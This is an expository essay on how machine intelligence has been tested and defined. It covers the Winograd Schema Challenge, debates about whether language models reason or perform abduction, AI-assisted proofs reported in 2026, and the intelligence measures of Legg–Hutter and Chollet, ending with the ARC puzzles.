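A much simpler method soon did better. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let language models calculate which version was more probable. For a version of the trophy sentence that ends "too big", the calculation is

Q = P("is too big" | … because the trophy) / P("is too big" | … because the suitcase).

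Each P is the probability the model assigns to the final words, given everything before them. If Q is greater than 1, the method picks the trophy. Suppose the two versions differ only in the probability of "big", which is 0.02 after "the trophy is too" and 0.01 after "the suitcase is too". Q is then 2, and the method gives the right answer. With "small" in place of "big", the right answer is the suitcase, so Q has to be below 1 for the method to get it right.

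Fourteen models combined in this way got 63.7% of the full set of 273 sentences right, compared with 52.8% for the previous best system. Trinh and Le concluded that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". They were inferring a general ability from performance, and the score was weak evidence for it, because a system that knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well. A commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), replied that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the reasoning that language requires, but scores still rose quickly.

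| Date | System | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 related problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | Full set of 273 | 57% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | Full set of 273 | 64% |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | Full set of 273 | 73% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on similar sentences | Full set of 273 | 90% |
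| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training for the task | Full set of 273 | 88% |

People got 92% in a study that used about half of these sentences, so the best models were by then roughly level with them.

The researchers behind the 90% result had also built a larger and supposedly harder replacement, WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences and used an algorithm to remove those that gave the answer away. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people scored 94% on it and the first models 79.1%, and that GPT-4 later reached 87.5% after seeing a few examples. A system trained specially for such tasks had already passed 91% by 2021. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the sentences were defective. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

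### What the designers concluded

Kocijan and colleagues accept that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, but they deny that this shows the models have common sense. They wanted a test that was easy for people, was easy to mark and adequately measured common-sense reasoning, and they now think they achieved only the first two.

Several colleagues had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy thought it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, the 2022 paper's lead author, was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 73%.

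Some of the sentences did contain shortcuts. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk of repairing roofs far more often than trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These sentences alone can't explain the high scores, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only 57%. A stronger objection is that RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences, so its score may reflect practice at one kind of puzzle. When researchers changed the training and scoring to allow for such problems, the scores of specially trained models dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis did not cover models without special training, such as GPT-3.

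They also say they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns just because people seem to use it. In Block's terms, they took the behaviour as proof of a particular way of producing it. They now recommend broader tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

Today's chatbots routinely do both, so the 2022 verdict looks too gloomy in one respect. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that success with pronouns was not necessarily even progress towards common sense. They were right about the systems of 2019, few of which could do much with the sentence about a trophy and a suitcase except answer the question. But larger models built by the same method later answered nearly all the easy questions in Google's exam on a single try. The Winograd scores were therefore a fairly good early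 sign of what the method could do, despite being poor evidence of any one model's abilities.

Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, think the challenge's designers started from a mistaken picture, typical of early AI, of how understanding a sentence relates to knowledge of the world. Without that picture, resolving pronouns appears to test only competence in language. Kehler's reversed sentence supports them, since it shows how far the form of a sentence can determine what a pronoun refers to, even for people. They conclude that no purely linguistic test is likely to tell us much about common sense or genuine intelligence. This is harder to accept, because we judge one another's common sense largely by what people say. It also implies that even years of sensible advice about packing would be weak evidence that a model has common sense.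 Anyone who takes this view should say which non-verbal test would count, such as whether a robot can pack an unfamiliar suitcase.

### Larson after the language models

When Larson spoke to Farsight, some time after the summer of 2022, he still expected machines to fail at understanding language. He said a language model would not grasp the difference between his riding a horse and a horse riding him. He also said he would be convinced an AI was intelligent if it passed a legitimate test of language understanding.

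By 2026 Larson had changed his mind about what the machines could do. In *After AI*, a post in his newsletter, he describes "a quantum jump" in AI capability in his own field, language processing. He complains that Anthropic used his 2021 book as training data without permission, and says its model then "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had presented there as notorious challenges for AI. Those answers alone are weak evidence, because a model trained on the book may have seen his discussion of the questions. But Larson doesn't dismiss them for that reason, and he clearly thinks the improvement extends well beyond these questions.

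Larson is disappointed by how it came about. Researchers removed a constraint on earlier models with attention, a mechanism that lets a model relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Companies then added enormous amounts of computing power and text. He writes that "we didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves", or about how people solve problems.

That is a reasonable complaint about cognitive science, but the complaint in his book was mainly about what AI would be able to do. He could say that his old questions were never a legitimate test of understanding, but he would then need to describe a better one. He also goes too far in saying that we learned nothing about ourselves. The designers of the Winograd sentences were experts on common sense, and they were wrong about what their test would take, so our impression of how we do something may be a poor guide to what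 the task requires.

Larson has written another book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, with the investor Chee-We Ng, but it had not come out by early December 2026. An early trade listing gave a publication date of 27 October 2026, a later bookseller's listing gives 11 May 2027, and Larson mentions January in his post. According to the publisher's description, Larson and Ng argue that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of meaning, consequence or purpose. They say that intelligence emerges from interaction with the world, guided by goals and feedback, and they want developers to build systems that support human judgment instead of imitating people. The description repeats Larson's earlier claim about induction but does not mention abduction.

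### Which premises survive

Larson was right that nobody knew how to program abduction, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody knew how to program a general solution to the pronoun problem either, and the people who tried made little headway. Trinh and Le's models then beat every earlier score on the full set with no hand-written rules about pronouns. To reach his conclusion, Larson also has to assume that engineers must understand an ability before they can build a machine that has it. Farsight's interviewer came close to this point by asking whether general intelligence might emerge from sheer complexity, and Larson replied that he had no strong scientific position on that. His own remark about nature counts against the assumption, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it.

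Larson's claim that existing AI performs only deduction and induction could be about how developers train a model or about what the trained model does. It is roughly correct about training. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, agrees that language models rely on induction, but argues that this kind of induction looks for the circumstances that make a difference to an outcome. That seems more accurate than Larson's "counting machines", since a model that handles Winograd's pair has to respond to the one word that changes the answer. But a system can learn from examples and then do something other than induction. Schoolchildren learn to write proofs largely by studying worked examples, and the proofs they write are deductions. We therefore can't tell from the training alone whether a model can perform abduction.

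Larson's forecast that deep learning would saturate failed most clearly. In 2021 he thought it was nearing its limits, but within about five years he was describing a quantum jump that had come largely from more computing power and text.

Larson's claim that abduction is a separate form of inference is about logic, so no test score could refute it. The claim is plausible for thinking up a new explanation, which neither a rule nor a tally of past cases supplies. It is less plausible for choosing among existing explanations, since ordinary probability theory is enough for that, as in the example of the rain and the cleaning truck.

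Whether general intelligence requires abduction depends on what "abduction" means, which is the best objection Larson's reviewers raise. The Independent Institute's reviewer notes that philosophers still dispute the exact form of abduction, and complains that Larson uses the vague term as a catch-all for human intelligence. Others define it differently. The Critic describes it as guesswork, speculation and intuition. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) define it as inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, while Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, test whether language models can infer hidden hypotheses behind observed behaviour. A model that does well by one definition might do badly by another.

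Larson uses "abduction" for activities as different as Copernicus's astronomy, Dupin's detective work and the recognition of an azalea, then treats it as the single ingredient that machines lack. This is close to the reification that Schlinger objected to in talk of intelligence. With a term this broad, a critic can blame any failure by a machine on a lack of abduction and dismiss any success as imitation.

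Two other reviewers thought Larson had misidentified what machines lack. Viraj Kulkarni, in The Wire Science's *In Erik Larson’s New Book, a Cogent Case*, finds the central argument persuasive but objects that Larson never defines intelligence and assumes the human kind is the only kind. Hasselberger doubts that abduction is the core of human intelligence. He argues that resolving an ambiguous sentence has a definite goal, so we can at least imagine training an algorithm to do it. Friendship and most conversation have no such goal, he says, and understanding them requires a life in which things matter. His point about ambiguous sentences has held up well. The rest of his argument concerns whether a machine has a mind that cares about anything, which scores on pronoun tests can't settle.

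Larson's main point was that general AI is not inevitable, and a sceptic can still hold that view. A sceptic can also doubt that a model resolves pronouns the way people do. It is also reasonable to doubt that the Winograd results are much evidence about abduction in Peirce's sense, because every question came with two possible answers, so a model only had to choose between explanations someone else had already thought of. To find out whether a machine can come up with a good explanation itself, researchers have to give it problems without a list of answers.

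## New explanations and proofs produced by AI in 2025 and 2026

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers, and in 2026 AI solved or helped solve some of the most famous. In October, models at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of the theory of computing relied. In November, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Less than a year earlier, four researchers had argued that language models only appear to reason. They could still be right if a system can make discoveries by a process that doesn't deserve to be called reasoning. But then it is unclear whether saying that a system "only appears to reason" helps us predict what it will do next.

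### The argument that the reasoning is only apparent

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that language models work by chance and correlation, though their output looks like abduction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and writes by sampling from those probabilities.
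2. People wrote the text it learned from, and much of that text records how they reasoned from evidence to an explanation.
3. When a user asks for an explanation, the likely continuation therefore has the form of one, sometimes with rival hypotheses and a verdict.
4. The model never checks these hypotheses against the world.
5. So it produces the appearance of abduction without performing it.

Weak abduction is proposing a hypothesis, and strong abduction is picking the best of several. In a made-up example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. An imagined model suggests that Bob either slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped it, and picks slipping because the coffee was spilt.

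That is a poor reason. Bob can't slip on coffee unless someone has spilt it, but a man who faints with a cup in his hand might also spill it nine times in ten. The spill then favours slipping by only 10 to 9, so which explanation is more likely depends almost entirely on how often people slip and how often they faint, which the reply doesn't mention. Floridi and colleagues add that models tend to offer an explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information.

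They answer five objections, and the most serious is that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that such a model resembles a student who has seen many worked solutions and matches each new problem to one of them, so it may fail when the format changes slightly. This is their most useful reply, because anyone can test it. The best models in Google's exam sometimes got close variants of easy questions wrong, but they usually answered all the variants correctly.

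Another objection is that abduction requires a grasp of causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues partly defend the models. They say a model that has read about smoke and fire many times can answer questions about what causes smoke, even though it has never pushed a cup off a table to see it fall. That lack of physical experience probably matters for a kitchen robot, but it matters much less in number theory, where mathematicians have no physical experience of the subject either.

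They also consider whether the argument applies to newer kinds of model. GPT-5.1, the newest they discuss, writes hidden working before it answers, and they count this as more text completion. They say that adding a separate "abduction engine" would only confirm that the model couldn't manage alone. This makes the thesis too easy to defend, since no success could count against it. We usually accept that people who do long division on paper are really dividing, even though they rely on written working.

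Their account of sampling also gives too little weight to training by reward. They describe a model's answer as the most common continuation in its training text. But rewarding a model for correct solutions makes it more likely to produce the steps that led to them, whether or not those steps were common in the text.

### Proposing an explanation and choosing one

Whether models perform abduction depends partly on what the word covers. Salimi and colleagues trace the confusion to Peirce, who described abduction in one place as forming an explanatory hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Most scholars think he meant the first, but philosophers today often use the word for both. Floridi and colleagues accept that models generate candidate explanations but object that the models don't validate them. On the usual reading of Peirce, validation comes after abduction, so the objection would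 have to be about how models generate the explanations.

Tests of choosing between explanations are easier to run. In one widely used test, a model picks which of two statements better explains a short story, and Floridi and colleagues report that models often come close to human accuracy. But the title of a study they cite for this result refers to language models answering multiple-choice questions "without the question". If a model can pick the right option from the options alone, its score is weak evidence that it compared explanations.

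Proposing an explanation is harder to mark, because a good one may not have occurred to the marker. Floridi and colleagues describe a study in which investigators asked GPT-4 how a crime might have happened and found some of its hypotheses new and worth exploring, even if they proved wrong. Salimi and colleagues tested models, including GPT-5.4, on both stages, using material from everyday stories to medical diagnosis. They warn that higher accuracy does not necessarily indicate genuine explanatory inference. They also criticise tests that allow only a single answer, whereas a doctor who suspects an infection can order a blood test and reconsider.

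### Old answers and new ones

Even in mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether an answer is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the model had found solutions already in print, and that Weil took the post down. The literature search was still useful.

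In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, and this time there was no earlier solution to find. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools in an area where nobody seems to have tried them. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that it "just executed like an amazing mathematician". People then cleaned up the proof, and experts thought it would have been less convincing without that work.

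The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the view that models echo common explanations, since a model that did so would have picked up the same belief.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The solver must find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^n steps, which is about 1,000 for 10 switches and more than 10^90 for 300.

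Researchers found better methods, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. They conjectured that, for some number c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. If c were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double this minimum.

To refute the hypothesis, someone has to find a method for which the number of extra switches needed to double the work keeps growing. A method that took 2^√n steps for n switches would be enough. With 100 switches, adding 21 would double the work, and with 10,000, doubling it would require adding 201.

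OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that one of the company's internal models had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. By this account, the model came up with the central idea for answering a question that humans had posed.

Neither algorithm has any practical use. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables, or switches. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates a similar threshold for OpenAI's in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, where he shows that even the version that achieves OpenAI's main result tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The hypothesis is still false, because it was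 about puzzles of every size.

OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The idea behind such checking is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "if A then B". Checking such a list requires no insight, but a person still has to confirm that the last line matches the announced result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that the Lean statement was correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's.

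People also had to make the result readable. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026), OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding, verifying and releasing the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo said he could not read the first version at all, so the team produced a clearer one before publication.

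### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares the primes to a lottery in which each whole number x has a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the lottery's average by no more than about √n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. For example, there are about 10^38 primes up to 10^40, and the difference would be at most roughly 10^20.

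By October 2026 AI had proved a weaker version, which replaces √n with about n^(7/8) and so allows a difference of 10^35 in the same example. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have worked through the proof.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his account of working with Claude, Anthropic's model. Alpöge had the two of them work on combining two ideas he knew from a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

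Alpöge gives one example for other mathematicians. The proof descends from a method that Stepanov used on the related problem of limiting the number of points on a curve. In its simplest form, the method constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at each of N points. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so mN is at most D, and there are at most D/m points.

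Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because finding them would be something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead tried a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which takes the place of one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X.

Alpöge also wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". McDermott would have asked him to replace "Claude" with "G0034", which would make the description much less appealing. The suggestion of √X would matter just as much under either name, because it was a hypothesis that nobody had put on a list of options. Larson said nobody knew how to program that kind of thing.

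Alpöge is describing his employer's product, so his account of who did what deserves some caution. His timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the ideas did not all come from him and Claude. Credit can be openly disputed. When OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reported.

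The proof is correct, whoever had the ideas. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which other people checked within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written programs then checked the steps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Lean has had bugs that let through false proofs, but two of the other checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

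Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not yet why, as the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said within days of the proof's release (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. He says the written version has about 60,000 pages and admits that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). AI has therefore produced a proof but hardly an explanation, and Aaronson expects people to need years to work one out.

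### Who does the checking

Floridi and colleagues mainly object that models don't check what they generate. Anthropic has published an account of a smaller discovery in August 2026 that is relevant to this objection. Someone asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes.

According to Anthropic, about 650 ideas failed. About 60 sub-agents, which are further runs of the same model assigned parts of the job, then did numerical checks, searched for counterexamples, re-proved results from scratch and reviewed one another's work. Humans mostly offered encouragement at this stage. Claude recommended that a number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge and a colleague examined them, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

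Floridi and colleagues could answer that a team of sub-agents is the kind of added machinery they meant. But the referees were the same model, so they also did their checking by completing text. The evidence is limited because the Anthropic transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, and Claude wrote the notes that explain it.

A model's own checks are also less reliable than Lean's. Aaronson observes that several AI results without a Lean certificate have been withdrawn, but none with one. The comparison slightly favors Lean, since nobody announces the proofs it rejects, but the withdrawals do show that some errors get past whatever checks are done before publication.

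### Judging ideas without a checker

No program can check whether a research proposal is good. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, the month of the Riemann proof, two newer models scored near chance, as Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026).

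With 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 matches. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence of any skill. The difference between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck.

The lack of a checker is a plausible explanation. With a checker such as Lean, developers can grade a model's attempts automatically during training and discard the failures afterwards. Suppose that only one attempt in 650 at a theorem succeeds. After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%, and Lean will identify it. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to read through the attempts to find the four or five good proofs.

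But *TASTE* differs from theorem-proving in other ways. It tests how well a model chooses. The proofs depended on proposing ideas, which a model can do successfully even if it has hundreds of bad ideas for every good one. AI safety is also a young field with far less written about it than number theory. Its experts may be wrong, and people's own rate of 77% suggests that many of the pairs were close calls.

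Researchers could use mathematics to distinguish between these explanations. They could show a model two strategies for proving an unproved theorem, record which one it ranks higher, and later see which strategy led to a proof that Lean accepts. If models chose well, their difficulty with *TASTE* would probably have more to do with its subject or labels. If they did no better than chance, they would be bad at identifying promising ideas even in their best subject, and their successes would depend heavily on the proof checker.

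### What "only appears to reason" predicts

Floridi and colleagues' account suggests that models should do badly on problems unlike those in their training and should favour common explanations over rare ones. The results of 2026 count strongly against both predictions, at least in mathematics. Computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, so a system that could only repeat familiar views would have been unlikely to refute it.

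A third prediction is that a model can't tell its good hypotheses from its bad ones. This is still open, because Anthropic's August account and *TASTE* support opposite answers. A researcher could test it by asking a model to write a hundred new proofs and estimate the probability that each is correct before Lean checks them. If about nine in ten of the proofs it rated at 90% passed, and about half of those it rated at 50%, its ratings would be a useful guide to its errors. If the ratings were unrelated to the results, Floridi and colleagues would be right on the point that matters most to anyone who relies on these systems without a checker.

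Some people who use the phrase may mean only that nothing in the machine understands what it writes, as Searle said about the man in the room, without intending any prediction. If so, the Riemann proof is not evidence against them, but they have also given no reason to distrust the next proof.

Knowing how Block's machine found its replies was enough to deny it credit for them. Knowing that a model samples its words isn't enough, because sampling explains only how the model picks each word from the probabilities, not how √X came to have a high probability.

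## Two definitions of intelligence written for machines

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence in a way that applies to any machine, whether or not it reasons or understands. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a system by how well it does in every environment a computer could simulate. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks, not how well it does at tasks. He also published a set of puzzles to test this, which became one of the best-known benchmarks in AI.

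### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals" across many different environments. Here, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

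In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Another example requires planning. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and nothing for climbing, but the reward for sliding down is over five times the total for resting two turns. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom.

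Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action after any possible history.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program could describe and that pay a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
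- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting by simplicity favours agents that expect the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why success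 should count for less in an environment that takes longer to describe.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it excels in one environment and fails in almost all the others. A simple program that only records which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

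### Three environments and two reference machines

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing elsewhere, while agent B earns the full reward in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

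A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.125 + 0.03125, or about 0.16, so A counts as more intelligent. But program lengths depend on the reference machine, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Another machine might have a built-in command for the third environment and none for the first, so that the programs for those two environments swap lengths. A then scores about 0.03 and B scores 0.375, which reverses the ranking even though neither agent has changed.

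Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. A translator lets a program for one machine run on another, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Each bit of change doubles or halves a weight, so the 3 bits in the toy case can change it eightfold, and 100 bits can change it by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

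Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was much worse, and called the score "entirely subjective". They show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. One can choose a machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action determines the entire reward. If doing nothing earns the full reward and any other first action earns none, the idle agent scores at least 0.999 and every agent that starts by acting scores at most 0.001.

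The same trick works against AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which earns the maximum score when it plans with the reference machine used to score it. If AIXI plans with a badly chosen machine, it starts out almost certain that departing from some fixed routine will permanently end all reward. It therefore keeps to the routine and never gets the evidence that would correct this error.

Leike and Hutter describe these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to and from an ordinary machine doesn't help much, because one of the rigged machines needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs and still keeps AIXI to its routine unless the expected reward falls below 0.001. We also can't avoid the weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well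 in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ever beats another in this way, because some environment always punishes the first and rewards the second.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel complained that nobody has a principled way to weight the things an intelligent system might do. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't remove that difficulty, because the weights depend on which reference machine one chooses. The choice would matter less if success in some environments correlated with success in others, as language models' scores on different benchmarks do, but nothing guarantees this across all computable environments.

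No one can calculate the score either. To be sure of K, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run for ever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Statisticians can't check a sequence for every possible pattern, but they still test whether it looks random. Similarly, Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a large sample of environments. Nguyen regards formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations to study rather than as foundations for the field, which seems right for this one.

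Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that Legg and Hutter's definition fits some systems poorly, since a program that generates pictures has no obvious environment, goal or reward. They could treat a viewer's rating as the reward, but then the score would measure how well the program pleases that viewer, and someone would have to decide whose ratings count.

### Why Chollet does not count skill

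In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that could also be used to learn many other things. The people who wrote a chess program did most of the learning for it. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

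He argues that developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. With enough examples, even a program that only repeats what worked in the most similar situation it has seen could master any video game. OpenAI's program Five beat top Dota 2 players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

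Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Leaving aside some averaging, each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

A task's value is how much the person measuring cares about it. Chollet defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by program lengths. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If a system's starting state supplies 100 of those bits, its prior knowledge is 0.1. If 500 bits are still missing after combining the starting state with the simplest program that handles all the practice examples, the difficulty is 0.5. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives as it practises, and it can exceed 1 for a slow learner, which needs the same information many times.

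Suppose two systems reach the same skill on this task, each starting with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the fast learner needed 0.4 of experience, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. If the slow learner needed 1.9, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9), or 0.25. On this task the fast learner counts as four times as intelligent, although an examiner who saw only their final results could not tell them apart.

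Chollet includes the difficulty term because the simplest rule that fits past cases may fail on new ones. He imagines points on a line, where −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right. Chollet thinks a system has to keep information that looks useless now in case it needs it later, whereas Legg and Hutter stress preferring simple explanations.

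Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either, for the same reason. But it is less sensitive to the choice of reference machine when solutions are long, because it uses program lengths in ratios rather than as exponents of two. A difference of 10 bits is only 1% of a 1,000-bit program. Chollet acknowledges that the other choices, of tasks and their values, remain subjective.

The two definitions are closer on efficiency than they seem. Legg and Hutter leave computing power out of theirs, arguing that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, because slow learners miss rewards. Ng treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly capable and slow to learn. That is closer to how we usually talk, since we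 still call an expert intelligent even if she took twenty years to become one.

### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several shapes and the second shows only the shape that appears most often. In another, a red object slides across the grid until it touches a blue one.

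Solvers have to produce the entire answer grid, including its size, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts. A typical grid of 9 by 10 squares can be filled with ten colours in 10^90 ways, so guessing has almost no chance of succeeding, whereas guessing on the Winograd sentences was right half the time.

Chollet tried to control what prior knowledge solvers could use. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what some psychologists think people are born with, such as a grasp of small numbers and simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals. He made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so that developers couldn't solve those first and write the answers into a program.

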